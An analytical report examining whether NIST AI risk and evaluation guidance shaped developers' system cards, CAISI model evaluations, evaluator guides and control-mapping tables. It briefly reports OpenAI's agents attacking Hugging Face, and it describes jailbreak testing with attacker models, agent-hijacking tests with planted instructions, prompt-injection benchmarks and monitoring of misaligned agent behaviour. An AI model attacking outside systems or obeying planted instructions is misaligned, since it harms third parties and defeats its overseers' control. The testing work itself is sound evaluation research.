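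| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | Section headings, as far as threat modelling | None | Preparedness Framework |

The count of zero citations covers only parts of four cards, so it is a much weaker finding than zero citations in four complete cards. In OpenAI's Astra card, a reference to NIST's misuse guidance would fit best in the chapter on preparedness, which starts on page 71 and covers the most dangerous capabilities. It is not yet established whether that chapter contains one.

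### Where else a citation could be

Since Opus 5.5, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Announcements* dates to 9 November 2026. It is unclear what the company cites in its card for them, or what Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM cite in any of their cards.

NVIDIA's model cards are worth searching early. NVIDIA says in its Frontier AI Risk Assessment that it stores all relevant data from its risk evaluations in these cards, after comparing the remaining risks with its own Trustworthy AI principles. A NIST citation in a card could therefore appear beside an actual assessment. Firms that sell to enterprises may also have a commercial reason to cite NIST, because a bank or hospital that uses the AI RMF would want its suppliers to use it too. This is a guess about customers, though, and the reason applies more to the general framework than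 to the two 2024 texts.

Even within one company, other cards may be more likely to cite AI 600-1 than the flagship model's. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the company's list of recent cards, includes one for ChatGPT Images 2.6 that covers image provenance and another for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. NIST concentrated the profile's suggested actions on four subjects, including content provenance, and synthetic abuse material is among the profile's twelve risks. A citation of the profile seems more likely in either of these cards than in a chapter on cyber-attacks.

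Some cards also depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. If OpenAI had cited NIST in the GPT-5 card, it could have relied on that citation instead of repeating it in the update. Anyone using the GPT-5.2 card as a comparison from 2025 therefore has to search all three cards.

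A search for "RMF" would produce a false match in xAI's card. xAI writes that it is "following our Risk Management Framework (RMF)", meaning the company's own safety framework, which has the same date as the card. That framework sorts risks into malicious use and loss of control, which doesn't correspond to NIST's four functions or to the twelve risks in AI 600-1. "NIST", "600-1" and "800-1" are safer search terms.

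### What developers give as the source of their tests

OpenAI takes its most consequential threshold from its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the model's release, says that Astra meets the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At this level, a model with suitable tools can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help. The GPT-6.2 card groups its tests by the threshold each one informs, under headings such as "Evaluations used to assess High biological capabilities".

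For less catastrophic harms, OpenAI uses other in-house sources. It built its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations, from examples in real use and scores the answers against its safety policies. Its tests for users under 18 follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. To test resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse, it had attacker models such as its own GPT-Red write the prompts. OpenAI kept one attacker out of Astra's training and had it write half of the prompts, to test whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks.

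Many of these subjects also appear in AI 600-1, including violence, sexual content, emotional reliance on a chatbot and attacks on the AI system itself. The overlap doesn't prove much, because any company with hundreds of millions of users would run into the same problems. OpenAI titles its chapter on false content "Hallucinations", while NIST uses the term "confabulation". This is only slight evidence against NIST's influence, because a team that had worked through the profile's list might still prefer the familiar word.

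Anthropic also names its sources in its executive summary, where it says it tested Opus 5.5 for several risks "as outlined in our RSP and Frontier Compliance Framework" (the RSP is its Responsible Scaling Policy). On chemical and biological weapons, it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known kinds of weapon, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. It says Opus 5.5 shares several weaknesses that had already disqualified an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the CB-2 level. On AI research, it looked for a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and found none. The company cites its own policies for this whole group of tests. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, finds the same pattern in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the company presents its reasons for releasing the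 model under the RSP.

One of OpenAI's test categories, AI self-improvement, can't have come from either of the 2024 NIST texts. Given the limits of those texts, a developer would find little in either on models that speed up AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first released model to meet its High threshold for this capability. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company ran five tests for it. In one, the model had to find out why OpenAI's research experiments had failed, and in another it had to shorten the time needed to train a small language model.

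### Developers credit the people who build their tests

Developers do name outsiders whose tests they use. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a 2025 Anthropic card reported cyber-attack tests using two benchmarks, CyberGym and Cybench. Anthropic also used 23 private hacking challenges developed with the security firm Irregular, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Another card in the comparison names four public question sets for biology and chemistry, including WMDP Bio and BioLP-Bench.

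Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition describes a model card in which the developer reported adding 50 hacking challenges, in four categories including reconnaissance and operational security, that followed a framework it had recently published. This link would count as a claimed derivation if the framework came from NIST. By contrast, Meta's card for a Llama model gave minimal detail and no numbers about cyber tests, so readers cannot trace any influence on them, from NIST or elsewhere.

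These habits make the absence of NIST's name somewhat more informative, but tests and guidance aren't quite comparable. A company credits Irregular because it ran Irregular's challenges. Guidance such as AI 800-1 gives advice on choosing and interpreting tests, and engineers may not think advice needs a credit. A match between a card and the draft's evaluation appendix would be equally hard to interpret, since NIST drew that appendix from existing approaches.

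### Two tests compared with the NIST draft

When a card has no citation to follow, the best substitute is to check the design, baseline and pass mark of any tests that resemble something in AI 800-1.

The Astra card's section on forecasting resembles the comparison of past predictions with real impact in Practice 1.3 of AI 800-1. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and counted how often its monitoring flagged more serious misaligned behaviour. Astra received roughly half as many flags as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

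The two approaches otherwise differ. OpenAI was forecasting what a model would do on its own, while NIST wants developers to forecast what malicious people would do with it. NIST also recommends comparing a model with the tools an attacker already has, whereas OpenAI compared its model in this simulation with its own previous one. OpenAI's summary of the result doesn't give a pass mark either. As far as the summary describes it, the design depends on OpenAI's internal traffic and can be explained without any influence from NIST.

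The difference in baselines extends beyond this test. In its overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is harder to jailbreak, better aligned and safer with harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 mainly with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Customers can use such comparisons to see whether a product has improved, but the previous model may already have been dangerous, so they don't establish the marginal risk that NIST emphasized in the second draft. These summaries can't show that the companies ignored marginal risk, since a chapter on biological weapons could still compare the model with search engines or textbooks.

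The GPT-6.2 card includes a biological test, Bio-Probe, that is closer to NIST's subject. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, for which the company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model is given an experiment's context and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results are unpublished, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

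OpenAI calls the test "internal, exploratory" and says it wants to learn whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test. Its description mentions no NIST passage, and a test that a company calls exploratory probably has no pass mark that could have come from NIST. The dates do allow for some NIST influence, since NIST published its chemical and biological appendix in January 2025 and the academics ran their experiments in 2025 or 2026. But to show that NIST was the source, someone would have to find the same unusual design in the appendix and rule out that it came from the biologists and outside testers who advise OpenAI.

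### Testing by CAISI is not a citation of its guidance

Cards often name outside evaluators, and readers can easily mistake a government evaluator for a government standard. OpenAI's Astra card has sections on alignment tests by UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) and by Apollo Research. For GPT-6.2, thezvi lists UK AISI and Irregular as evaluators for cyber-attacks, and SecureBio and Sequitur Research for biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the model's external testers.

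CAISI isn't among the testers named in these places. If a card did name it as a tester, that would show contact between the company and CAISI, but not that the company used CAISI's guidance. To show that the guidance shaped its own work, the company would have to write something like "We chose the baseline for this test by following AI 800-1, Practice 1.3."

The abbreviation AISI can also mislead readers, because before June 2025 it could mean either CAISI, under its old name, or its British counterpart. In the 2026 cards, "UK AISI" has no connection with NIST's drafts.

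### What silence in a card could mean

If a card doesn't mention NIST, the developer may never have used NIST's guidance, or its staff may have read AI 800-1, improved a test and seen no reason to say where the idea came from.

Samadi's argument gives some support to the second possibility. Samadi believes that NIST's importance lies in standardizing the vocabulary organizations use to document and communicate AI risk, and an organization can adopt that vocabulary without citing NIST. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a separate article by Samadi, compares system cards with the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile. The comparison is Samadi's own, so it isn't evidence that any developer made the same one.

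NIST could also have influenced a card indirectly. Anthropic says its tests follow its Frontier Compliance Framework, which SB 53 requires to cover standards. If Anthropic drew on NIST when it wrote the framework, it could apply that material in every later card without naming NIST again. The law's clause on standards applies to the framework, not to the report that accompanies a new model, so companies have little legal reason to repeat the name in a card. This may be why OpenAI and xAI name the AI RMF in their frameworks. It also means that a missing NIST citation is weaker evidence against NIST's influence in a card than in a framework.

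Still, I think the evidence favours the view that NIST had no effect on the main structure of the tests. Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy before either NIST text came out. Samadi also cites a 2023 UK government report that described a developing practice of linking evaluations to risk thresholds, safeguards and governance. Developers therefore had another source for the idea of linking tests to capability thresholds, and they credit their own policies for it. The absence of NIST citations is much weaker evidence that NIST had no effect on smaller matters, such as the choice of a baseline or the records a team keeps.

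A card could settle the question if the developer explained why its methods had changed. OpenAI already does this for changes with other causes. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that it imposed strict controls on training and evaluations after the Hugging Face incident, in which its own agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. It introduced its Production Benchmarks because models were scoring close to the maximum on the older tests, which left little room to measure progress. It retired two tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) for much the same reason. If OpenAI had added a baseline because of AI 800-1, it could have said so in one sentence, and readers could have checked that statement against the card for the previous model.

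Uncredited use would be harder to detect. The best sign would be an unusual item from the draft that first appeared in a developer's cards soon after the draft was published, such as a table comparing past forecasts of misuse with what happened after release. If several companies added such a table within a few months, coincidence would be hard to believe, although one company might have copied another.

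Strong evidence that NIST had no effect would require a developer to disclose the origin of each test, baseline and pass mark, with none of them traceable to NIST. A company that had read AI 800-1 and chosen another method could also say so and explain why, as NIST asks in the draft.

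## What evaluators' reports cite

CAISI wrote AI 800-1, so its model evaluations are the most likely place to find the draft in use. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, the latest jointly with UK AISI. CAISI doesn't cite AI 800-1 in the four published from December 2025 onward. In the three from 2026, it also doesn't cite AI 800-2 or AI 800-3, NIST's newer texts on evaluation.

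It is not yet established what CAISI cites in its full report on the first evaluation, which covered three DeepSeek models. In later evaluations, CAISI refers readers to that report for methods, so if it cites AI 800-1, this finding would be considerably weaker.

| Model tested | Published | Compared with | Main result | Source given for the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | None in the press release |
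| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, three DeepSeek models | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek report |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the frontier | The 2025 report and item response theory |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | The 2025 report and item response theory |
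| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and leading US models | 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack, on average | Earlier reports and item response theory |

### What CAISI measured

The first evaluation had a political purpose that AI 800-1 doesn't share. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI therefore compared the models' cost, their adoption and how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, none of which AI 800-1 covers.

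Other parts of the same evaluation did concern misuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on the US models.

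In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported only separate scores for each benchmark. The model solved 40.0% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On problems based on a Stanford mathematics tournament, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, slightly higher than GPT-5's 91.8%.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. The model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. It scored only 44%, compared with GPT-5.5's 78%, on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with US models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could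 not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the closest of the five evaluations to the subject of AI 800-1. It tests a model from the Chinese company Z.ai for cyber capabilities, agent hijacking and safeguards as well as general ability. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it didn't refuse any of ten exploit-building tasks without openly malicious wording.

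### Where CAISI's methods come from

CAISI credits ExploitBench to Carnegie Mellon researchers and the science benchmark FrontierScience to OpenAI. It ran its agents with Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. NIST says that CAISI used AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, for earlier hijacking tests on a Claude model from October 2024. The four footnotes in the GLM-5.2 report link to Z.ai's announcement, UK AISI's page on FrontierScience and two model-hosting websites.

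CAISI also drew on developers' guidance for elicitation, which means getting models to perform at their full ability. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with their developers' recommended settings. On mathematics, it gave the models a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Several of CAISI's choices match the draft anyway. In Practice 4.1, NIST recommends adjusting prompts to maximize a model's performance and keeping test questions out of training data. Keeping questions out is easier with an unpublished test such as PortBench. In Practice 4.2, NIST suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards. CAISI measured the US models' capabilities with system-level safeguards switched off, then tested safeguards on the public versions.

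In the draft, NIST also tells evaluators to account for any gap between their own efforts and what an attacker could do. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact, but anyone who downloads the model can remove that training. CAISI accounted for this gap by describing its safeguard results as a lower bound, because it had measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

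These are ordinary practices, so the matches are poor evidence that the draft shaped the tests. The same centre also produced both documents, so its staff could have based the draft on how they already tested models.

Threat profiles would be better evidence because they are more distinctive, but the GLM-5.2 report has none. CAISI found that the model would help build exploits, but it didn't estimate how likely anyone was to use that help or how much damage would follow. CAISI doesn't mention in its evaluations that the AI 800-1 draft begins with threat profiles.

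The draft's status may explain part of this. In a June 2026 copy of its page of CAISI updates, NIST still listed the second draft but no final version. In work for the Trump administration, CAISI may also have seen little reason to cite a draft that its predecessor wrote under President Biden's revoked executive order. That is a guess, and CAISI hasn't explained the omission.

### AI 800-2 and AI 800-3

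CAISI doesn't cite AI 800-2, a draft it released in January 2026 under its new name and for an audience that includes outside evaluators, so neither Biden-era origins nor a focus on developers explains the omission. The draft covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers. Most of the tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro were of this kind.

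The omission makes more sense given how CAISI wrote the draft. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that the practices reflect the centre's experience evaluating frontier models with leading US organizations, along with research at NIST and elsewhere. It also asks readers which practices are already established and which are only emerging. The guidance therefore came at least partly from CAISI's own evaluations, so a later CAISI evaluation that cited AI 800-2 would partly be citing the centre's earlier work.

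AI 800-3, from February 2026, is a more promising source of changes in evaluation methods. NIST's *New Report* explains that evaluators often report a single accuracy score without saying whether it means "benchmark accuracy" or "generalized accuracy". Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. Benchmark accuracy is its performance on those particular questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them. The estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because the 100 questions are a sample.

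NIST demonstrates how to estimate generalized accuracy with statistical models called generalized linear mixed models. An evaluator can use them to estimate each AI system's capability and each question's difficulty at the same time. NIST tried the approach on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, uses a closely related method. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. CAISI gives each AI model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

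pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converts the capabilities to a scale on which 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so for any given task GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving it.

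The dates are consistent with AI 800-3 having influenced CAISI. In December 2025, CAISI gave only separate scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, but less than three months after AI 800-3 came out, it was combining scores with a statistical model. CAISI's formula can also be written as one of the mixed models that NIST recommends. Unless the full 2025 DeepSeek report already used the formula, this is the closest CAISI's evaluations come to showing a change in method.

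But the formula isn't specific to AI 800-3. CAISI credits item response theory and says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts well. Since CAISI helped to write AI 800-3, the same group may have developed the guidance and the evaluation method together. AI 800-3's more distinctive advice is to say which kind of accuracy a score represents, and CAISI does not use that distinction in its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. Even if AI 800-3, a 2026 text, did change CAISI's statistics, that would not be evidence of any influence from the two 2024 texts.

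CAISI promised a fuller account of its statistical method, which could settle where the method came from. That account may be slow to appear. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the centre no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed.

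### Evaluators outside NIST

The strongest citation of NIST by evaluators is also of AI 800-2. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators who run automated tests, says it "builds on" existing documents, most notably AI 800-2. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

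The network ties that general credit to particular advice. It takes three principles for designing a test from AI 800-2:

- Comparability: evaluators should grade every model's answers in the same way. They may still vary the prompts if they want each model's best performance.
- External validity: the test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.
- Cost control: evaluators should choose a number of questions and trials that gives reliable results within their budget.

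The network also refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on setting objectives and matching tests to tasks. It keeps its own term, "capability elicitation", for what NIST calls "performance optimisation".

The guide claims to derive from NIST's work, which is a stronger form of citation than any developer gives the 2024 texts in the frameworks and cards described above. But the citation's value as evidence is limited. The network developed the guide from its members' work, so American officials may have helped write the sentences that credit NIST. The guide is also advice on how to test, so it doesn't show that any evaluator has changed a test because of it.

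The network relies on other sources for subjects that AI 800-1 covers. For tests of AI agents, it recommends METR's example protocol and two academic papers alongside AI 800-2. For human uplift studies, it recommends guidance from RAND, a US research institute. AI 800-1 describes both kinds of test in its appendix on evaluation, but the network doesn't mention AI 800-1 in its advice on scope, choosing evaluations or designing a protocol.

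The only UK AISI report considered here is its preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI. The report credits Carnegie Mellon for ExploitBench and refers readers to earlier reports for the statistics, but it doesn't cite a NIST text. One report with an American co-author is too little to establish what UK AISI cites when it works alone.

It is still unclear whether METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio or RAND cite AI 600-1 or AI 800-1 in their 2025 and 2026 reports. At least METR and RAND have their own guidance to draw on, as the network's recommendations show. The passages to check in each report are those describing who the imagined attacker is, what the evaluators compared the model with, and how they tried to bring out its full ability.

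### Measuring uplift over existing tools

In Practice 1.3, NIST recommends comparing a model with the tools an attacker already has, including existing AI models. The recommendation is specific enough that a reader can check whether an actual test followed it.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 compares it with GLM-5.2, which as of June 2026 was the most cyber-capable model that people could already download. Moonshot AI was about to let anyone download Kimi K3, so the difference between the two models is a rough measure of what the release would add for an attacker who relies on downloaded models.

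*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, and the institutes don't explain the change, so scores from the two reports shouldn't be mixed. The evaluators also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

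This test provides the information that NIST recommends gathering, but nothing suggests that the institutes ran it because of the recommendation. They don't describe the comparison as a measure of marginal risk. Evaluators routinely compare a new model with the best earlier ones, and CAISI had done so for Kimi K2 Thinking to assess which country was ahead.

Comparing models also leaves out the person using them. In its appendix on evaluation, NIST says that many tasks can't be neatly divided between a human and an AI system. Evaluators then have to test the two together to get a directly meaningful result. In a laboratory uplift study, for example, people use an AI assistant to plan and correct an experiment. None of CAISI's four evaluations from December 2025 onward includes such a test.

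The design of uplift studies almost certainly didn't come from AI 800-1. The studies of biological attack planning that NIST reported in AI 600-1 compared language models with search engines, and researchers designed them before the first draft of AI 800-1 came out. A later study that gives one group a chatbot and another only the internet may simply be based on those earlier ones.

### Commercial testers and the twelve risk categories

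A commercial testing firm can easily use the language of NIST's guidance without using its methods. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in partnership with CAISSI, the successor to CAISI. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's research lead says the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a language model.

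According to FedScoop, DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions that experts selected and evaluators with doctorates reviewed. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored around 67%. The company also found that models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. These results measure the models' chemistry knowledge and how often they answer risky questions. FedScoop's account mentions no novices taking part, so the results don't show what a novice could do with the answers. By the standard of NIST's appendix, DualChem is a question-and-answer test, and Scale's mention of uplift is a claim about what the scores might imply.

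DualChem also shows how easily an evaluator can add a category from AI 600-1 to a benchmark. Its questions cover areas of chemistry such as molecular design and synthesis, so Scale could place the whole benchmark under "CBRN information or capabilities", the first of NIST's twelve risks, without changing any questions. The label would be accurate and might be useful to a customer with a list of NIST categories, but AI 600-1 would have had no influence on the test.

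The same problem affects any red-teaming report that sorts its findings by the twelve risks. A firm may have designed a test for each risk on NIST's list, or it may have run its usual hostile prompts and sorted the results afterwards, and the finished tables could look identical. It is still unclear whether any commercial report labelled this way used the categories to choose its tests, and a firm's statement that its service is "aligned with NIST" shouldn't settle the question.

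The risks that a red team can't easily test are a better check of whether a firm planned its work from AI 600-1. Hostile prompts can expose privacy leaks, hateful content or help with malware, but they can't measure environmental damage from computing power, and they reveal little about whether a developer knows where its training data and third-party components came from. A firm that planned from the profile would have noticed these gaps before testing began. Its plan would include another method for those risks, such as measuring energy use or inspecting supplier records, or list them as left out. If a firm reports only prompt tests but claims to cover all twelve risks, it most likely added the labels afterwards.

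## Industry bodies and tables that map existing controls to NIST

Industry bodies publish formal mappings, while a testing firm that sorts old results under NIST's twelve risks is making an informal one. The formal mappings are tables in which each row matches a passage of a NIST text with a control, meaning a rule or safeguard that a company can adopt and an auditor can check. Their citations are much more detailed than those in the developers' frameworks and cards, often down to a single action in AI 600-1. But, as with any mapping, a row alone doesn't show whether the control or the NIST passage came first.

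### How a mapping table is made

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a catalogue of security and compliance controls. Its publisher also issues tables that map the catalogue to outside laws and standards, including *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1*, dated 27 March 2026. To make this table, the publisher split the NIST text into single statements and looked for SCF controls related to each one.

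The method is set out in an earlier table, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2023* (2024). The mapper first chooses what to compare: the wording of the two passages, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. The mapper then picks one of five relationships, which SCF bases on NIST IR 8477, NIST's own report on mapping one document to another. If N is everything the NIST statement asks for and C is everything the control asks for, the five are:

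- Subset of: N lies entirely within C.
- Intersects with: N and C overlap, but each contains something the other lacks.
- Equal: N and C have the same content.
- Superset of: C lies entirely within N, so the control covers only part of the statement.
- No relationship: N and C have nothing in common.

The mapper can also score how strong a match is. In the AI 600-1 table, SCF typically gives 10 to a subset, 5 to an overlap and 0 to a statement for which it has no control.

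One row pairs GOVERN 1.1, an AI RMF subcategory, with the SCF control CPL-01. GOVERN 1.1 calls for an organization to understand, manage and document legal and regulatory requirements involving AI. CPL-01 calls for "mechanisms" that help a company identify and implement relevant statutory, regulatory and contractual controls. SCF compares the results of carrying out the two, labels their relationship "intersects with" and rates its strength as 5.

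That judgement is reasonable, because a company that follows either text will find out which laws apply to its AI and act on them. Unlike GOVERN 1.1, CPL-01 also covers contracts and laws unrelated to AI, but it lacks GOVERN 1.1's explicit mention of documentation.

The row can be true without any change to CPL-01. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, adopted the control in 2022 and its lawyers have kept a register of applicable laws ever since. The row became true of Larch's control when NIST published GOVERN 1.1 in January 2023, without Larch doing anything. SCF's wording of CPL-01 was also the same in March 2026 as in May 2024, two months before NIST published the final AI 600-1. SCF's 2024 table also matched the control to a clause of ISO/IEC 42001, again with "intersects with" and a strength of 5.

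SCF's columns cover the relationship, its basis and its strength. There is no column for when SCF wrote a control, or why.

### Broad controls and specific actions

Other rows pair quite specific NIST suggestions with very general controls:

| NIST statement, shortened | SCF control, shortened | Relationship | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-1.4-001: prevent systems from generating child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images or illegal content | GOV-01: put governance controls in place | Intersects with | 5 |
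| GV-1.7-001: make sure that systems can be deactivated when necessary | AAT-01: have effective policies and practices for AI risk | Intersects with | 5 |
| GV-1.3-003: before developing highly capable models, plan regular tests for CBRN and offensive cyber misuse | AAT-10: test and evaluate AI throughout its life | Subset of | 10 |
| GV-1.7-002: consider certain factors when retiring a system, including users' emotional entanglement with it | None | No relationship | 0 |

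A company could satisfy GOV-01 with a security committee and a set of policies even if its image generator had no filter for abuse material. That is consistent with "intersects with", which means only some overlap, but a customer who saw GV-1.4-001 marked as met in a supplier's summary could easily assume the filter existed.

GV-1.3-003 is the action in this table closest to what frontier developers test for, and SCF gives its match with AAT-10 the top score. The score means that a full programme of AI testing would include tests for weapons and cyber misuse. However, AAT-10 covers testing for security, resilience and compliance and does not mention weapons or cyber misuse. A company might reasonably think it had met the control after checking a customer-service chatbot for data leaks. The top score is therefore no evidence that any company runs biological tests.

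SCF relies on one control, AAT-01, far more than the others, matching it to 14 of the first 32 AI 600-1 actions in the table. These include actions on the origin of training data, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities and the ability to switch a system off. AAT-15.2, under which a company defines who may deactivate an AI system and on what criteria, would have suited the last of these better, and SCF uses it elsewhere in the same table. Another mapper could reasonably have chosen differently, so the rows depend partly on one organization's judgement.

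AAT-01 fits so many actions because its wording almost certainly came from NIST. In March 2023, Secure Controls Framework (2023) announced a new group of AI controls, AAT, mapped to the AI RMF that NIST had published in January. The AI RMF's Govern 1 category, as reproduced in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025), calls for policies, processes, procedures and practices on "the mapping, measuring, and managing of AI risks" to be in place, transparent and implemented effectively. AAT-01 repeats this nearly word for word. As that similarity would suggest, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) lists Govern 1 as a subset of AAT-01 with a strength of 10.

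This is good evidence that a NIST text led to a new control, but the text was the AI RMF, not AI 600-1. It shows a change to a catalogue, not what any company using the catalogue did next.

### Gaps that stayed open

An empty row is where a mapping could start a change, and SCF's table has some. Four of the first 32 actions have no SCF control. Three of the four were already empty in July 2025, in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025):

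- GV-1.3-001 lists factors for sorting generative AI systems into risk tiers, such as possible malicious use and psychological effects on people.
- GV-1.6-003 lists what a company's inventory of such systems should record, including known issues, where data came from and which foundation models lie underneath.
- GV-1.7-002 lists factors to consider when retiring a system.

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) kept adding AI controls after July 2025. The release notes for *SCF 2025.3* list a new control on the inventory and life cycle of AI models and agents, and another on AI threat modelling. Judging by its title, the first appears related to GV-1.6-003, but that row was still empty in March 2026. SCF also still matched NIST's action on threat modelling only with TDA-06.2, a control called simply "Threat Modeling". The new controls may be narrower than their titles suggest, or SCF may have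 carried over the old rows without checking them against the new controls. Either way, the three gaps were visible for more than eight months and SCF did not close them in the table.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud services, has a larger mapping project. CSA's *AI Controls Matrix* originally contained 243 control objectives in 18 domains and came with a mapping to AI 600-1. TrustThink's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) gives the release date of CSA's matrix as 10 July 2025. CSA had asked for public comments on a draft of the mapping by 16 June, according to its *AICM mapping to NIST 600-1* (2025).

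AI 600-1 was therefore almost a year old when the matrix came out, and CSA could have written controls in response to it. But many of the controls have an older source. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, describes the matrix as a superset of CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix, with one entirely new domain, Model Security. Its 13 controls cover subjects such as poisoned models, prompt injection and the protection of model weights. CSA might be expected to credit NIST for particular controls here, but Bregkou describes them without crediting NIST for any.

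CSA revised the matrix in 2026. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives, and Bregkou reports how well they match five outside texts. NIST was the weakest match of the five, with no gap for 18 controls, a partial gap for 119 and a full gap for 110. For ISO/IEC 42001, 145 controls have no gap and only five have a full gap.

Each of the 110 full gaps is a CSA control with no counterpart in the NIST texts, so it marks a place where CSA's matrix goes further, not a flaw that CSA needed to fix. According to Bregkou, the gaps arise because the AI RMF and AI 600-1 deal with risk and leave infrastructure security to texts such as SP 800-53, whereas CSA includes controls for data centres, encryption keys and business continuity.

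Finding out what CSA might have learned from NIST would require a list of which of the more than 200 actions in AI 600-1 have no CSA control. CSA apparently had this in mind, because the security company Tripwire wrote that it expected a reverse mapping "to identify gaps". Bregkou's totals don't include one. Version 1.1 has four more controls than the first release, but Bregkou links the revised specifications to a new version of the Cloud Controls Matrix, not to any gap found against NIST.

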